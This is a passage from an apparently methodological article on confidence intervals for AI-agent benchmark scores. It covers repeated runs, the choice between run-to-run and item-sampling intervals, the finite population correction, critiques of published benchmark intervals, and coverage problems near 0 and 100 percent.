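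The number of runs can also distort the estimated correlation. For GPT-4o on Level 3, it fell from 0.43 with two runs per question to 0.30 with 64, and Mustahsan and colleagues recommend at least 32 runs for complex tasks partly because of such drifts. Most of the drift probably comes from their formula, which uses the variance of the observed pass rates as the between-item variance without subtracting q/K. With few runs, some of the within-item variance is therefore counted as between-item variance. For GPT-4o on Level 2, this omission alone would raise the estimate at two runs from 0.66 to about 0.71, close to the 0.706 they reported. With the subtraction, two or three runs are enough for a rough figure. Zhou and colleagues tested this by estimating the correlation from two or three runs on half of their problems and comparing it with the estimate from the other half. The typical error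 was about 0.1, compared with 0.08 when they used all five runs on both halves.

Counts are *overdispersed* when they vary more than the binomial distribution allows, as EpiBench's do in the table of observed and expected items. A common model for such counts is the beta-binomial. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Polo and Mesquita, 2026) describes it as a model in which each item's success probability comes from a beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 and can take many shapes. The item's number of passes then follows a binomial distribution with that probability.

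In *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, a 2026 workshop paper, Buran and Čadek found overdispersion even after accounting for each agent's ability and each task's difficulty. A beta-binomial version of their model fitted the results markedly better on both AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and Toolathlon, a benchmark of agents that use software tools. The ranking of agents hardly changed, but standard methods substantially underestimated the uncertainty.

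This is another argument against pooling, but it is less of a problem for the t interval over items. If an agent is unexpectedly good at one task and bad at another, the difference adds to the spread of the pass rates, which s² measures. The t interval would not account for variation that affects many items at once, such as timeouts from a slow server throughout an evening's runs.

### How many runs are worth buying

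With the EpiBench estimates of q and τ², the variance formula predicts the margin for any number of runs:

| Runs per item | Total runs | Margin of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 106 | ±9.6 points |
| 2 | 212 | ±8.9 |
| 3 | 318 | ±8.7 |
| 5 | 530 | ±8.5 |
| 10 | 1,060 | ±8.3 |
| Unlimited | | ±8.2 |

Increasing the runs per item from one to three reduces the margin by about 0.9 points, and further runs could reduce it by at most another 0.5. Adding items reduces the margin much more. One run on each of 212 items would give a margin of 6.8 points, compared with 8.9 for two runs on each of 106.

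With unlimited reruns, the interval's width would be its single-run width times the square root of the intraclass correlation. For EpiBench this factor is √0.72, or 0.85, so reruns can narrow the interval by at most 15 percent. Zhou and colleagues found a limit of 14 percent for their median model and 23 percent for the model that benefited most. Reruns had little variation to average out because all five runs had the same result on about 80 percent of the problems. But the study used single answers at a temperature of 0.3, and reruns could help more at the higher temperatures that many evaluations use.

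Reruns help more in Miller's example, which assumes that true success probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. In that case τ² is 1/12 and q is 1/6, so the intraclass correlation is only 1/3. Compared with one run per item, two runs cut the variance by a third, four by half, and six by five ninths. Reruns can remove at most two thirds of the variance, which would make the interval 42 percent narrower. But an even spread doesn't fit EpiBench. It would put 26 or 27 of the 106 items in each of the four groups, from no passes to three, but only 9 items passed once and 13 passed twice.

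Miller generally advises increasing K until q/K is much smaller than τ², after which more runs make little difference. By that standard, EpiBench's three runs are plenty, since q/K is already about an eighth of τ². Reruns help more when two agents attempt the same items, because much of the variation in difficulty between items cancels out in the comparison. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) found that on the mathematics benchmark MATH500, run-to-run noise in such comparisons was typically about twice the noise from the choice of questions.

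For a single agent's score, one run per item (K = 1) is best when the total number of runs is fixed and there are plenty of items. With B runs in total, the variance is τ²/n + q/B, and only the first term depends on how the runs are divided among items. Mustahsan and colleagues give an example with 400 runs and a τ² five times as large as q. Running 100 items four times each gives a standard error 68 percent lower than running 10 items 40 times each. By the same formula, running 400 items once each would lower it by a further 47 percent.

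Good items are often expensive, though, because someone has to write each one and check that its grader works. Zhou and colleagues take this into account with a standard result from two-stage sampling. A budget buys fewer items if each item gets more runs, and the variance for a given budget is proportional to

(τ² + q/K) × (cost of an item + K × cost of a run)

Multiplying this out leaves one term that grows with K, τ² × K × cost of a run, and one that shrinks, q × cost of an item / K. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens at

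K* = √( (cost of an item / cost of a run) × q/τ² )

For GPT-5.5 on EpiBench, q/τ² is about 0.38. Suppose an expert spends several hours writing and checking each item, which costs $500, and a run costs $5. Then K* = √(100 × 0.38), or about 6 runs per item. Now suppose a script extracts items from public code repositories for $2 each, while a run takes hours of computing and costs $20. Then K* = √(0.1 × 0.38), or about 0.2, which in practice means one run per item and as many items as the budget allows. EpiBench's three runs per item would be the best choice if an item cost about 23 times as much as a run.

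The calculation changes if several agents will attempt the same items, because they share the cost of writing each item but each agent needs its own runs. EpiBench, for example, has 16 combinations of model and harness. With that many agents similar to GPT-5.5, the $500 problem costs about $31 per agent, and the best number of runs drops from six to two.

A rough estimate of the costs is enough, since the variance changes slowly around its minimum. Zhou and colleagues calculated that using five runs on their benchmark makes the interval only 1.3 percent wider when 16 would be ideal, and 9 percent wider when the ideal is 1.6.

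Most people who test an agent use an existing benchmark and can't add items. They should run every item once before running any twice. After that, more runs are the only way to narrow the interval, and they are worth doing only if the interval would narrow enough to justify the cost.

### Why lowering the temperature is no substitute

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to 0 to get rid of q, even though this seems to take less compute than other methods. He gives two reasons under the heading "Don't touch the thermostat!" and illustrates them with true-or-false questions.

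In one example, the model's chance of answering correctly at temperature 1 is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the items. At temperature 0 it always gives its more likely answer, so every chance above one half becomes 1 and every chance below it becomes 0. The within-item variance falls from 1/6 to 0, but the between-item variance rises from 1/12 to 1/4. With one run per item, the total variance is 1/4 at both temperatures, so the interval is no narrower at temperature 0. Lowering the temperature also means that reruns can no longer narrow the interval, because they reduce only within-item variance.

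Temperature can also change the score itself. In Miller's other example, the questions' chances of being answered correctly are spread evenly from 1/3 to 1. The mean score is 2/3 at temperature 1, but it rises to 75 percent at temperature 0 because three quarters of the questions have a chance above one half. The between-item variance also increases about fivefold, from 1/27 to 3/16. An evaluator who wants to know how a model performs at temperature 1 would get a biased answer by testing at temperature 0, and repeating the test would not reveal the bias. Wang points out that averaging several runs leaves the expected score unchanged.

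For multiple-choice questions that a model answers in a single token, Miller recommends reading the probability of the correct answer from the model, which removes q without changing the temperature. This doesn't work for an agent, because its success depends on a long series of actions and their results. Lowering the temperature may not make an agent's scores steadier, as Bjarnason and colleagues found on SWE-bench Verified.

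## This benchmark, or tasks like it: what the interval refers to

GPT-5.5 scored 45.0 percent on EpiBench, and two different 95% intervals around that score are both correct. The first, ±2.9 points, is for the pass rate GPT-5.5 would reach on the benchmark's 106 problems over unlimited runs. The second, ±8.7 points, is for the pass rate it would reach on the larger population of problems that those 106 represent.

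With θᵢ again standing for the agent's true success probability on item i, the narrow interval estimates

(θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θₙ) / n

and the wide one estimates μ, the average of θ over the whole population. In NIST's *New Report*, the February 2026 announcement of its publication AI 800-3, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology calls the first quantity *benchmark accuracy* and the second *generalized accuracy*. The best estimate of both is usually the same number, the score itself, so a reader can't tell from the score which one an evaluator had in mind.

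### Both intervals from the same runs

An interval for benchmark accuracy leaves out the between-item variance τ², so its standard error depends only on the within-item variance q:

√(q / (n × K))

For GPT-5.5, q is 0.069 and there were 318 runs, which gives a standard error of 1.5 points and an interval from 42.1 to 47.9 percent. This is a *run-to-run interval*. The t interval from 36.3 to 53.7 is an *item-sampling interval*, because it also allows for chance in which items the benchmark contains. The earlier Python example needs two more lines:

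```python
se_fixed = np.sqrt(q / (n * runs))    # these 106 items only
print(mean - 1.96 * se_fixed, mean + 1.96 * se_fixed)   # about 0.421, 0.479
```

With 100 runs per problem, the run-to-run interval would be ±0.5 points, while the item-sampling interval would stay at its limit of about ±8.2 points.

Of two tasks, the one with the narrower run-to-run interval can have the wider item-sampling interval. NIST compared two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems, on which a group of models averaged roughly 83 percent. One task asks about small tables of data and the other about whether logical arguments are valid. The models were more consistent across runs on individual table questions than on logic questions, but their performance varied more from one table question to another. With equal numbers of questions and runs, the table task would therefore have the narrower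 run-to-run interval and the wider item-sampling interval.

### Why treat the items as fixed

A random sample normally starts from a *sampling frame*, a list of every member of the population. Benchmarks rarely have one. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 100 coding tasks. The researchers worked with 39 engineers, kept tasks by 17 of them, and chose the final set to be difficult for current models. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench removed two tasks from version 4.0 because all the latest models solved them five times out of five. Nobody could say what chance any particular task had of being included in either benchmark. An item-sampling interval treats the tasks as a random draw anyway, whereas a run-to-run interval reflects randomness that actually occurred between runs.

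Sometimes a developer edits an agent's prompt, reruns the same 106 problems, and wants to know only whether the new score is higher because of the edit or because of luck in the runs. The answer doesn't depend on how the agent would have scored on other problems.

A benchmark can also include every task the agent will be used for. If a company wants an agent to produce the same 60 reports every month and tests it on all 60, there is no larger population of tasks to generalize to.

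### Why treat them as a sample

Most readers of a benchmark score don't need an agent to solve those particular items. SWE-bench, for example, takes its items from bugs that the projects have already fixed, so its score is useful as evidence about other bugs. Muralidharan and colleagues likewise conclude from EpiBench that "short-horizon epigenomics analysis remains difficult for current agents". That claim is about a kind of work, not just the benchmark's 106 problems, so a margin of 2.9 points is too small for it.

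Psychologists have had the same argument about experiments on language. In *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy* (1973), Herbert Clark criticised the common practice of using tests that treat the people in an experiment as a random sample but the words as fixed. Suppose a researcher times how quickly people recognise 20 nouns and 20 verbs. A significant result on such a test indicates that new people would probably show the same difference on the same 40 words. Researchers nevertheless reported it as a fact about nouns and verbs in general, although 40 other words might have shown the opposite. Clark wanted tests that treated both the people and the words as samples. On a benchmark, the runs correspond to the people and the items to the words.

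Wike and Church replied in 1976 that experimenters choose the words they test deliberately, so a model of random sampling doesn't fit. People choose benchmark tasks deliberately too, and this is the best argument for run-to-run intervals. But it doesn't justify using those intervals to draw conclusions about other tasks. If the benchmark's tasks aren't a random sample, its score is a less certain guide to other tasks, and a narrower interval makes it look more certain.

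For a published score, the item-sampling interval is usually the better choice. Its population is best understood as the tasks that the same authors would have written and kept under the same rules. For ExpertCrowd-SWE, those are tasks difficult enough to pass the selection, so an agent's score on ordinary change requests could be well outside the interval. A developer testing a change on a fixed set of tasks should use the run-to-run interval and claim an improvement only on that set.

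Psycholinguists now mostly use *mixed models*, which estimate the variation between people and between words together. NIST proposes one for benchmarks, the generalized linear mixed model. It uses the results of many AI models at once to estimate each one's ability and each question's difficulty, treating the difficulties as random draws from a distribution. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, this gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than averaging the question scores did. The narrower intervals depend on assumptions that the t interval over items doesn't need, such as the shape of the distribution of difficulties.

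### When the population is finite

The items may also be a random sample from a list of known length, which is a middle case between a fixed set and an unlimited population. Suppose a laboratory has a bank of N problems and tests an agent on n of them. If n is a large fraction of N, few problems are left untested, and the sample mean can't be far from the mean of the bank. Survey statisticians allow for this with the *finite population correction*, which multiplies the sampling variance by 1 − n/N.

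With repeated runs, the correction applies only to the between-item part, because testing more of the bank doesn't make the agent any less random on each problem:

Var(μ̂) = (1 − n/N) × τ²/n + q/(nK)

When n equals N, the first term disappears and the formula gives the run-to-run interval. When N is very large, the correction is close to 1 and the formula gives the item-sampling interval. If EpiBench's 106 problems were a random sample from a larger bank, GPT-5.5's margin would depend on the size of the bank:

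| Problems in the bank (N) | Margin of the 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 106 | ±2.9 points |
| 150 | ±5.3 |
| 200 | ±6.3 |
| 500 | ±7.8 |
| 1,000 | ±8.3 |
| Unlimited | ±8.7 |

The finite population correction makes little difference unless the benchmark includes a substantial share of the problem bank. Even when the benchmark contains 100 of the bank's 500 problems, the margin of error is only about a tenth smaller than it would be for an unlimited population.

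*FLYAOC* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) is a rare benchmark with a list of this kind. Agents read scientific papers and record what is known about fruit-fly genes. The researchers filtered the genes in the FlyBase database by research interest, available papers and usable answers, which left 314 candidates, and used 100 of them. The correction would multiply the between-gene variance by 1 − 100/314, or 0.68, and narrow an interval by at most 17 percent. For GPT-5-mini, which recovered 53.6 percent of the known gene functions, the margin would fall from 3.1 points to about 2.6.

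The correction isn't justified here, though, because Zhang and colleagues didn't choose the 100 genes at random. They ranked the candidates by how many answers the available papers support and took the top 100. Agents may do better or worse on the 214 genes with less evidence, and a formula that assumes random sampling can't be used to estimate the difference. Zhang and colleagues calculated their intervals by resampling genes and warn against reading those intervals as intervals for repeated runs.

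### What published intervals measure

ExpertCrowd-SWE reports both kinds of interval, which is unusual. Vrdoljak and colleagues ran seven models five times on each task and gave partial credit, so a run can score from 0 to 100 percent. Their main interval is calculated from the spread of the task scores and indicates how far a score might shift if the benchmark contained other, equally suitable tasks. They also report a run-to-run interval so that readers can compare their results with those of the benchmarks DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench.

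| Model | Score | Item-sampling margin | Run-to-run margin | Average standard deviation within a task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3% | ±4.7 | ±1.9 | 13.6 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7% | ±5.5 | ±1.5 | 7.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.5% | ±3.7 | ±0.4 | 16.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40.0% | ±4.3 | ±1.5 | 11.0 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 33.5% | ±3.3 | ±1.4 | 10.9 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32.5% | ±3.7 | ±1.4 | 13.0 |
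| Grok 4.6 | 32.2% | ±3.5 | ±1.2 | 10.1 |

For six of the seven models, the item-sampling margin is two to four times the run-to-run margin, similar to the ratio of three on EpiBench. For Claude Fable 5.1, the ratio is nine. Its results are the least consistent within tasks, but its run-to-run margin is the smallest. Vrdoljak and colleagues attribute this to its variability averaging out across tasks, but averaging can't account for a margin that small. A standard deviation of 16.9 points per run, averaged over 500 runs, gives a standard error of at least 0.76 points and a margin of about 1.5.

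The margin of 0.4 is probably a fluke of how they calculated it. They scored the benchmark separately for each of the five rounds of runs and used the standard deviation of those five scores, which can easily be close together by chance. They also multiplied the standard error by 1.96 instead of 2.776, the t multiplier for five values, so these intervals have only about 88 percent coverage. Estimating q from the spread within each task avoids both problems, because 100 tasks with five runs each provide 400 degrees of freedom instead of four. However, if each round runs as a batch, the five-score method can pick up disturbances that affect a whole round, such as a slow server.

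*BC-Bench* (Sun and Hansen, 2026) also relies on five scores. Its 101 tasks are in AL, the programming language of Microsoft's accounting and business software Business Central. Sun and Hansen calculated the interval with a *bootstrap*, which imitates repeating the experiment by resampling the data. The computer draws five scores at random from the original five, allowing repeats, and takes their mean. It does this 10,000 times, and the spread of the means gives the interval. With only five scores, a bootstrap interval is typically about two thirds as wide as a t interval.

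Sun and Hansen say their interval describes the agent's randomness on a fixed set of tasks. That suits one purpose of the benchmark, letting developers try out different instructions and tools for an agent. The interval is much less informative about AL programming in general. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code fixed 68.5 percent of the bugs, with an interval from 65.7 to 71.3. It solved half of the tasks on all five runs and averaged only about 38 percent on the rest. If the tasks are treated as a sample from a larger set, differences that large between them imply a margin of error of at least 6 points, more than twice the published 2.8.

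Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026) report an interval that doesn't match the score they define in *APEX-Agents*, a benchmark of 480 tasks from banking, consulting and law. They define the score as the chance that an agent passes a task picked at random from the benchmark itself, which is benchmark accuracy. But they bootstrap over tasks, which gives an interval for generalized accuracy. For Gemini 3 Flash, that interval runs from 20.7 to 27.3 percent around a score of 24.0 percent.

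An interval for the stated question would be much narrower than the published one. In the published results, Gemini 3 Flash passed 36.7 percent of tasks at least once in eight runs and 13.4 percent every time, so its results varied between runs on only about 23 percent of tasks. Even if it had a 50 percent chance of passing each of those tasks on any given run, the margin from run-to-run variation would be at most 0.8 points, compared with the published 3.3. The simplest remedy is to keep the interval and change its definition, since Vidgen and colleagues built the benchmark to find out whether agents can do professional work, not just these 480 tasks.

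Dong, Wei and colleagues (2026) plan to bootstrap over tasks too, because they expect tasks to vary more than repeated runs do. Their benchmark, *SkillBuffBench*, measures how much agents benefit from written instructions for specialised scientific work. Bootstrapping over tasks is the right choice for a claim about scientific work, but the benchmark has only four tasks so far, which is very few for estimating how much tasks vary.

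The Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard ranks GPT-5.5 in the Codex CLI harness first, with 83.4% ± 2.2, but Terminal-Bench doesn't explain the ±. When the project first released the benchmark, it said only that the error bars represent statistical certainty. Snorkel AI, a company that supports the project, describes the figure as a 95% confidence interval on its page *Terminal-Bench 2.0*.

If so, it must be a run-to-run interval. This Terminal-Bench series has 89 tasks, and the leaderboard's instructions ask for five runs of each. Treating all 445 runs as independent would give GPT-5.5 a margin of 3.5 points, and an item-sampling margin would be larger, but the published margins for all 13 entries are between 2.0 and 2.9. The ± could instead be a single standard error over tasks, but two runs on the same task would then have a correlation of only about 0.14, far lower than researchers have measured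 on other benchmarks. If the ± is a run-to-run interval, the correlation is about 0.6, which is ordinary, and the item-sampling margin is about 6 points.

### How many runs it takes to detect an improvement

The same distinction affects advice on how many runs to do. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many times two agents must each attempt the whole benchmark to give an evaluator an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference between them at the usual 5 percent significance level. The answer depends on σ, the standard deviation of single-run scores. The three columns use the lowest, median and highest values they observed on SWE-bench Verified.

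| True improvement | σ = 0.7 points | σ = 1.5 points | σ = 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 runs | 36 runs | 51 runs |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |

These numbers follow from a standard formula. If δ is the true improvement, each agent needs about

15.7 × σ² / δ²

runs of the benchmark, rounded up. The factor 15.7 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 sets the significance level and 0.84 sets the 80 percent chance of detection. Halving the improvement therefore quadruples the number of runs. The formula takes σ as known, which matters most for the smallest entries in the table, because an evaluator who runs each agent once has no way to estimate σ from the results.

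The table also applies only to a benchmark of 500 items. σ is √(q/n), so it grows as the benchmark gets smaller. With 100 similar items, σ would be about 3.4 points instead of 1.5, and detecting a two-point improvement would take about 45 runs instead of nine. Either way, each agent makes about 4,500 attempts in total.

Everything so far concerns accuracy on the benchmark itself. Bjarnason and colleagues measured σ by rerunning the same 500 items, so σ doesn't include variation from the choice of items. Nine runs per agent can establish that one agent is better on SWE-bench Verified, but not that it would be better on other bugs.

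Suppose neither version of an agent has any randomness, and on a benchmark of 500 bugs the new version solves 20 that the old one failed and fails 10 that the old one solved. The new version scores 2 points higher on every rerun, so σ is zero and a single run of each version measures the difference on these bugs exactly. But the gain comes from the 30 bugs where the versions differ, and another 500 bugs of the same kind would have produced a different mix of gains and losses. An item-sampling interval for the improvement runs from about −0.1 to 4.1 points, and no number of reruns would make it narrower.

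## Few items and scores near 0% or 100%

The t interval assumes that the mean of the pass rates is close to normally distributed, though the individual pass rates don't have to be. This means that the means of many benchmarks of the same size, drawn from the same population of items, should form a bell curve. How many items that takes depends on the agent's score. If an agent solves about half the items, its pass rates cluster about equally at 0 and 1, and because of this symmetry a few dozen items are usually enough. If an agent solves only one item in twenty, nearly all its pass rates are 0. Its mean can't fall below 0 but can rise much further, so the distribution of the mean stays lopsided until there are hundreds of items.

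The t distribution also assumes that the standard error doesn't depend on the mean, but near 0 and 100 percent it does. Near 0 percent, a benchmark that happens to contain few solvable items gives a mean that is too low and a standard error that is too small, so the interval is centered too low and is too short. Near 100 percent, a benchmark that happens to contain few items the agent fails gives a mean that is too high and a standard error that is again too small.

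### Impossible limits and zero width

SpatialBench-Long has 24 problems, each run three times. In Diks and colleagues' results, GPT-5.5 in the Codex harness passed two problems three times, two problems once and the other twenty never. Its score of 11.1 percent (8 of 72 runs) tied for the best. The standard error is 5.9 points and the multiplier for 23 degrees of freedom is 2.069, so the t interval runs from −1.1 to 23.3 percent.

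A success rate can't be negative, and this one can't be zero either, because the agent passed eight runs. Cutting the interval off at 0 makes it look better but doesn't change its coverage, because the true rate can't be below 0. The bigger problem is that the upper limit is probably too low as well, because the interval is symmetric around 11.1 percent and the plausible values are not.

Impossible limits are common on small benchmarks. If the runs of each item all agree, the t interval extends below 0 whenever the score is less than

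t² / (n − 1 + t²)

If each item's runs all pass or all fail, the lower limit of a 95 percent t-interval is negative for nonzero scores below about 3.6 percent with 106 items, 19 percent with 20 items and 50 percent with seven. With seven such items, a score of three out of seven gives an interval from −7 to 92 percent, and four out of seven gives 8 to 107 percent. Every possible score on those seven items gives an interval that either extends below 0 or above 100 percent or has zero width.

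The interval has no width when every item gives the same result, because s is then zero. Suppose an agent attempts seven items three times each and has a 5 percent chance of success on every run. The chance that all 21 runs fail is

0.95²¹ = 0.34

In about a third of such evaluations, the agent scores 0 and its "95% interval" is [0, 0], which doesn't contain the true rate of 5 percent. Nearly every other result gives an interval that contains 5 percent, so coverage is about 66 percent. Most of those intervals are still visibly wrong, because the lower limit is always negative when there are one, two or three passes in total, which happens 64 percent of the time. Fewer than 2 percent of these evaluations would produce an interval that looked normal.

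This example is favourable because all the items are equally hard, so the extra runs help. Suppose instead that the agent solves the same one problem in twenty on every run and never solves the rest. Its average is still 5 percent, but repeating the runs adds no information. The chance that a sample of seven problems includes no solvable one is 0.95⁷, or 70 percent, and coverage drops to 30 percent.

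### How coverage depends on the score

If an agent solves each item either on every run or on none, the number of solved items follows a binomial distribution, so the exact coverage of a 95% t interval can be calculated. The same coverage figures apply to any agent run once per item.

| Items | True score 5% or 95% | True score 10% or 90% | True score 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 30% | 52% | 88% |
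| 20 | 64% | 88% | 96% |
| 50 | 92% | 88% | 94% |
| 100 | 88% | 93% | 94% |

At a true score of 50 percent, 20 items are enough. At 5 percent, even 100 items are too few.

Coverage doesn't rise steadily with the number of items, because an agent can only solve a whole number of them. At a true score of 5 percent, an agent that solves one item of 50 gets an interval that reaches 6 percent and so contains the true score. With 100 items, the upper limit is about 3 percent if the agent solves one and about 4.8 percent if it solves two, so the interval misses the true score in both cases.

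The intervals also miss mostly on one side. With 100 items and a true score of 5 percent, about 12 percent of the intervals lie entirely below the true value and only 0.4 percent lie above it, whereas a good interval would miss 2.5 percent of the time on each side. Weak agents therefore tend to look weaker than they are, and strong agents stronger. In a safety test where success means doing something dangerous, the upper limit is the one that matters, and setting it too low understates the risk.

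### What simulations have found

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) give the best-known warning in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. The CLT, or central limit theorem, is the result that the mean of many independent values is close to normally distributed. The researchers drew 100 true accuracies uniformly between 0 and 1. For each accuracy, they simulated 200 evaluations at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), for a total of 80,000, and they repeated the experiment five times. Each question had one pass-or-fail result, independent of the others.

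With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval based on the normal distribution contained the true accuracy only 92.5 percent of the time, and less often with fewer questions. Bootstrap intervals, made by resampling the questions 10,000 times, also fell well short of 95 percent. The Wilson interval stayed close to 95 percent even on small benchmarks, as did a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all accuracies as equally likely. The Clopper–Pearson interval always contains the true accuracy at least 95 percent of the time, but it is wider than it needs to be.

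The 92.5 percent figure is an average over all true accuracies, and coverage is much lower near 0 and 100 percent than in the middle. With 100 questions, the normal interval covers a true accuracy of 50 percent about 94 percent of the time, but a true accuracy of 2 percent only about 87 percent of the time.

These results don't apply directly to the t interval over items. Bowyer and colleagues used the normal multiplier, 1.96, where the t multiplier would be 4.30 for three questions and 2.26 for ten. They also tested single runs. Averaging several runs gives some items pass rates between 0% and 100%, which makes the data a little less extreme. But the choice of multiplier can't explain the shortfall at 100 questions, where the t multiplier is 1.98.

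Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, tested the t interval itself. The paper accompanies evalstats, a free Python package that chooses a statistical method to suit the data. For pass-or-fail scores, Arawjo simulated twelve true pass rates from 2 to 98 percent, with 2,000 evaluations for each combination of pass rate and benchmark size. The coverage of four kinds of 95% interval was as follows:

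| Items | Normal | t | Bootstrap | Wilson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 69.1% | 72.2% | 69.4% | 95.6% |
| 30 | 80.3% | 83.5% | 79.7% | 95.9% |
| 50 | 87.5% | 87.8% | 87.8% | 95.2% |
| 80 | 90.1% | 90.3% | 90.4% | 96.0% |
| 100 | 91.3% | 91.4% | 91.4% | 94.6% |

The t multiplier adds about three percentage points of coverage with 15 or 30 items and almost nothing with more. It allows for s being somewhat too small when it is estimated from few items, but it doesn't correct for a lopsided distribution. When s is zero, the interval has zero width whether the multiplier is 1.96 or 2.4. In the worst combination, the normal, t and bootstrap intervals all had 16.6 percent coverage, probably because all three have zero width on the same data.

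Seven of the twelve pass rates in the table were within 10 points of 0 or 100 percent, so they test the intervals more harshly than most benchmarks would. Arawjo also drew small random subsets from real models' results on existing benchmarks and treated the full benchmark's score as the true score. The t interval contained that score 86.1 percent of the time with 15 items and 95.3 percent with 100.

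Having few items is much less of a problem when scores don't cluster at the ends of the scale. On simulated ratings from 1 to 5, the t interval had 94.5 percent coverage with 15 items. On scores that could take any value from 0 to 1, including some very lopsided distributions, it had 87.9 percent coverage with 15 items and 94.0 percent with 100. Pass rates averaged over a few runs fall between these scores and pass-or-fail results. They are closer to pass-or-fail when runs of the same item usually agree, as they did on EpiBench.

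Researchers in other fields have found the same pattern. Soboroff's *Computing confidence intervals for common IR measures* studied search engines, whose scores are also averages over a fixed set of test queries. Standard and bootstrap intervals both had excellent coverage except when the search engine performed very poorly. Bittmann compared t-tests, robust standard errors and bootstrapping for differences between group means, and found that intervals from all three contained the true difference too rarely when the data were skewed.

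There is less evidence on repeated runs. The evalstats package includes a version of the Wilson interval for them, but Arawjo left testing its multi-run methods to future work. The closest evidence comes from simulations by Zhou and colleagues, who used normal intervals over per-item pass rates. With 99 items, these are almost the same as t intervals. Coverage was about 95 percent for the two models that scored 35 and 64 percent, but 92.7 percent for Gemini 3 Flash, which scored 81 percent. So even with 99 items and five runs, a score of 81 percent is high enough to lower coverage by about two percentage points.

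Indeed's *bootstrap confidence intervals for llm evaluation* (2026) reports better results, but for an easier case. It simulated a model that sorts inputs into four categories with 70 percent accuracy. With 200 inputs and five runs of each, a normal interval calculated from each input's average contained the true accuracy 94.7 percent of the time. The score was far from 0 and 100 percent, and the intraclass correlation was only 0.025, so the 1,000 runs gave about as much information as 900 independent ones. Neither simulation used fewer than 99 items, so intervals for a few items with repeated runs and a score near 0 or 100 percent, the case that should worry evaluators most, remain largely untested.

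### A Wilson interval on the effective sample size

The ordinary interval uses a standard error calculated from the observed score, which is why it vanishes at 0. A Wilson interval instead tries every possible true rate μ. It keeps those for which the observed score is within 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is the one that μ itself implies, √(μ(1 − μ)/m), for a sample of size m. If an agent scores 0, a true rate of 5 percent still implies some variation, so the interval has to extend above 0. Solving for the limits gives

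(μ̂ + z²/2m ± z × √(μ̂(1 − μ̂)/m + z²/4m²)) / (1 + z²/m)

with z = 1.96. Neither limit can fall outside 0 to 100 percent.

For averaged runs, a reasonable choice of m is the effective sample size, which is the number of runs divided by the design effect, or about 130 for GPT-5.5 on EpiBench. These lines continue the earlier Python example:

```python
z = 1.96
m = n * runs / design_effect            # effective sample size, about 130
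centre = (mean + z**2 / (2 * m)) / (1 + z**2 / m)
half = z * np.sqrt(mean * (1 - mean) / m + z**2 / (4 * m**2)) / (1 + z**2 / m)

print(centre - half, centre + half)     # about 0.367, 0.535
```

The result is 36.7 to 53.5 percent, compared with 36.3 to 53.7 for the t interval. With 106 items and a score near the middle, the choice of method hardly matters.

It matters more on SpatialBench-Long. GPT-5.5's 72 runs in Codex have an intraclass correlation of about 0.73, so they carry about as much information as 29 independent runs. With that sample size, the Wilson interval is 4.0 to 27.2 percent, whereas the t interval was −1.1 to 23.3 percent. The Wilson interval that Diks and colleagues published is narrower, at 5.7 to 20.4 percent, because it treats all 72 runs as independent.

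This method estimates the design effect from the same few items as the score, so the estimate can be badly wrong. When every run has the same result, the design effect is undefined and the evaluator has to assume a value. For example, if all 21 runs on seven items fail, the Wilson interval is 0 to 15 percent assuming the runs are independent and 0 to 35 percent assuming runs of the same item always agree. The wider interval is safer because the results give no reason to think the runs were independent.

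### A beta-binomial model

A Bayesian interval can include the uncertainty about the correlation instead of fixing it at one value. Bowyer and colleagues built a suitable beta-binomial model for questions that come in groups, such as several about one passage of text. It also fits repeated runs if each item counts as a group and each run as a question. In this model, μ is the mean of the items' success probabilities and d controls how much they differ. A small d means the agent nearly always or nearly never solves each item, and a large d means all items are about equally hard.

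The calculation first draws thousands of random pairs of μ and d from a prior distribution, which describes what was plausible before the evaluation. This prior treats every μ from 0 to 1 as equally likely and gives d an average of 1. The calculation then weights each pair by the probability of the observed pass counts if that pair were true. Finally, it redraws from the pairs in proportion to their weights, and the middle 95 percent of the redrawn μ values form the interval.

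For GPT-5.5 on SpatialBench-Long, this gives an interval of about 4 to 27 percent, nearly the same as the Wilson interval computed with the effective sample size. For seven items on which all 21 runs fail, it gives roughly 0.2 to 29 percent.

The second interval depends heavily on the prior for d. A prior that made all the items equally hard would lower the upper limit to 15 percent, and one that made every item either always passed or always failed would raise it to 37 percent. These limits are almost the same as the two extremes for the Wilson interval. Twenty-one failures contain very little information about how much the items differ, and no statistical method can add what is missing. An evaluator who reports a Bayesian interval from so few items should also report the prior.

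### The bootstrap over items

A bootstrap over items resamples whole items, keeping each item's runs together. Its limits always fall between 0 and 100 percent, so it can seem to solve the t interval's problems.

If every item failed, every bootstrap resample fails too, so the bootstrap interval also has no width. On small benchmarks, the bootstrap interval is shorter than the t interval because it doesn't correct for the small number of items. With seven items, it is typically about a quarter shorter. Arawjo strongly advises against bootstrap intervals for evaluations with fewer than 100 items.

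Some evaluators also resample the runs within each chosen item, as version 0.2.0 of *evalstats* did by default when there were three or more runs. The pass rates already contain the noise from the runs, so resampling the runs adds much of that noise a second time. In Indeed's simulations, where nearly all the variation came from the runs, this raised coverage to about 99 percent and widened the intervals by about 30 percent. For Zhou and colleagues, whose runs mostly agreed, it widened the intervals by less than 5 percent and happened to bring coverage closer to 95 percent.

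### Choosing a method

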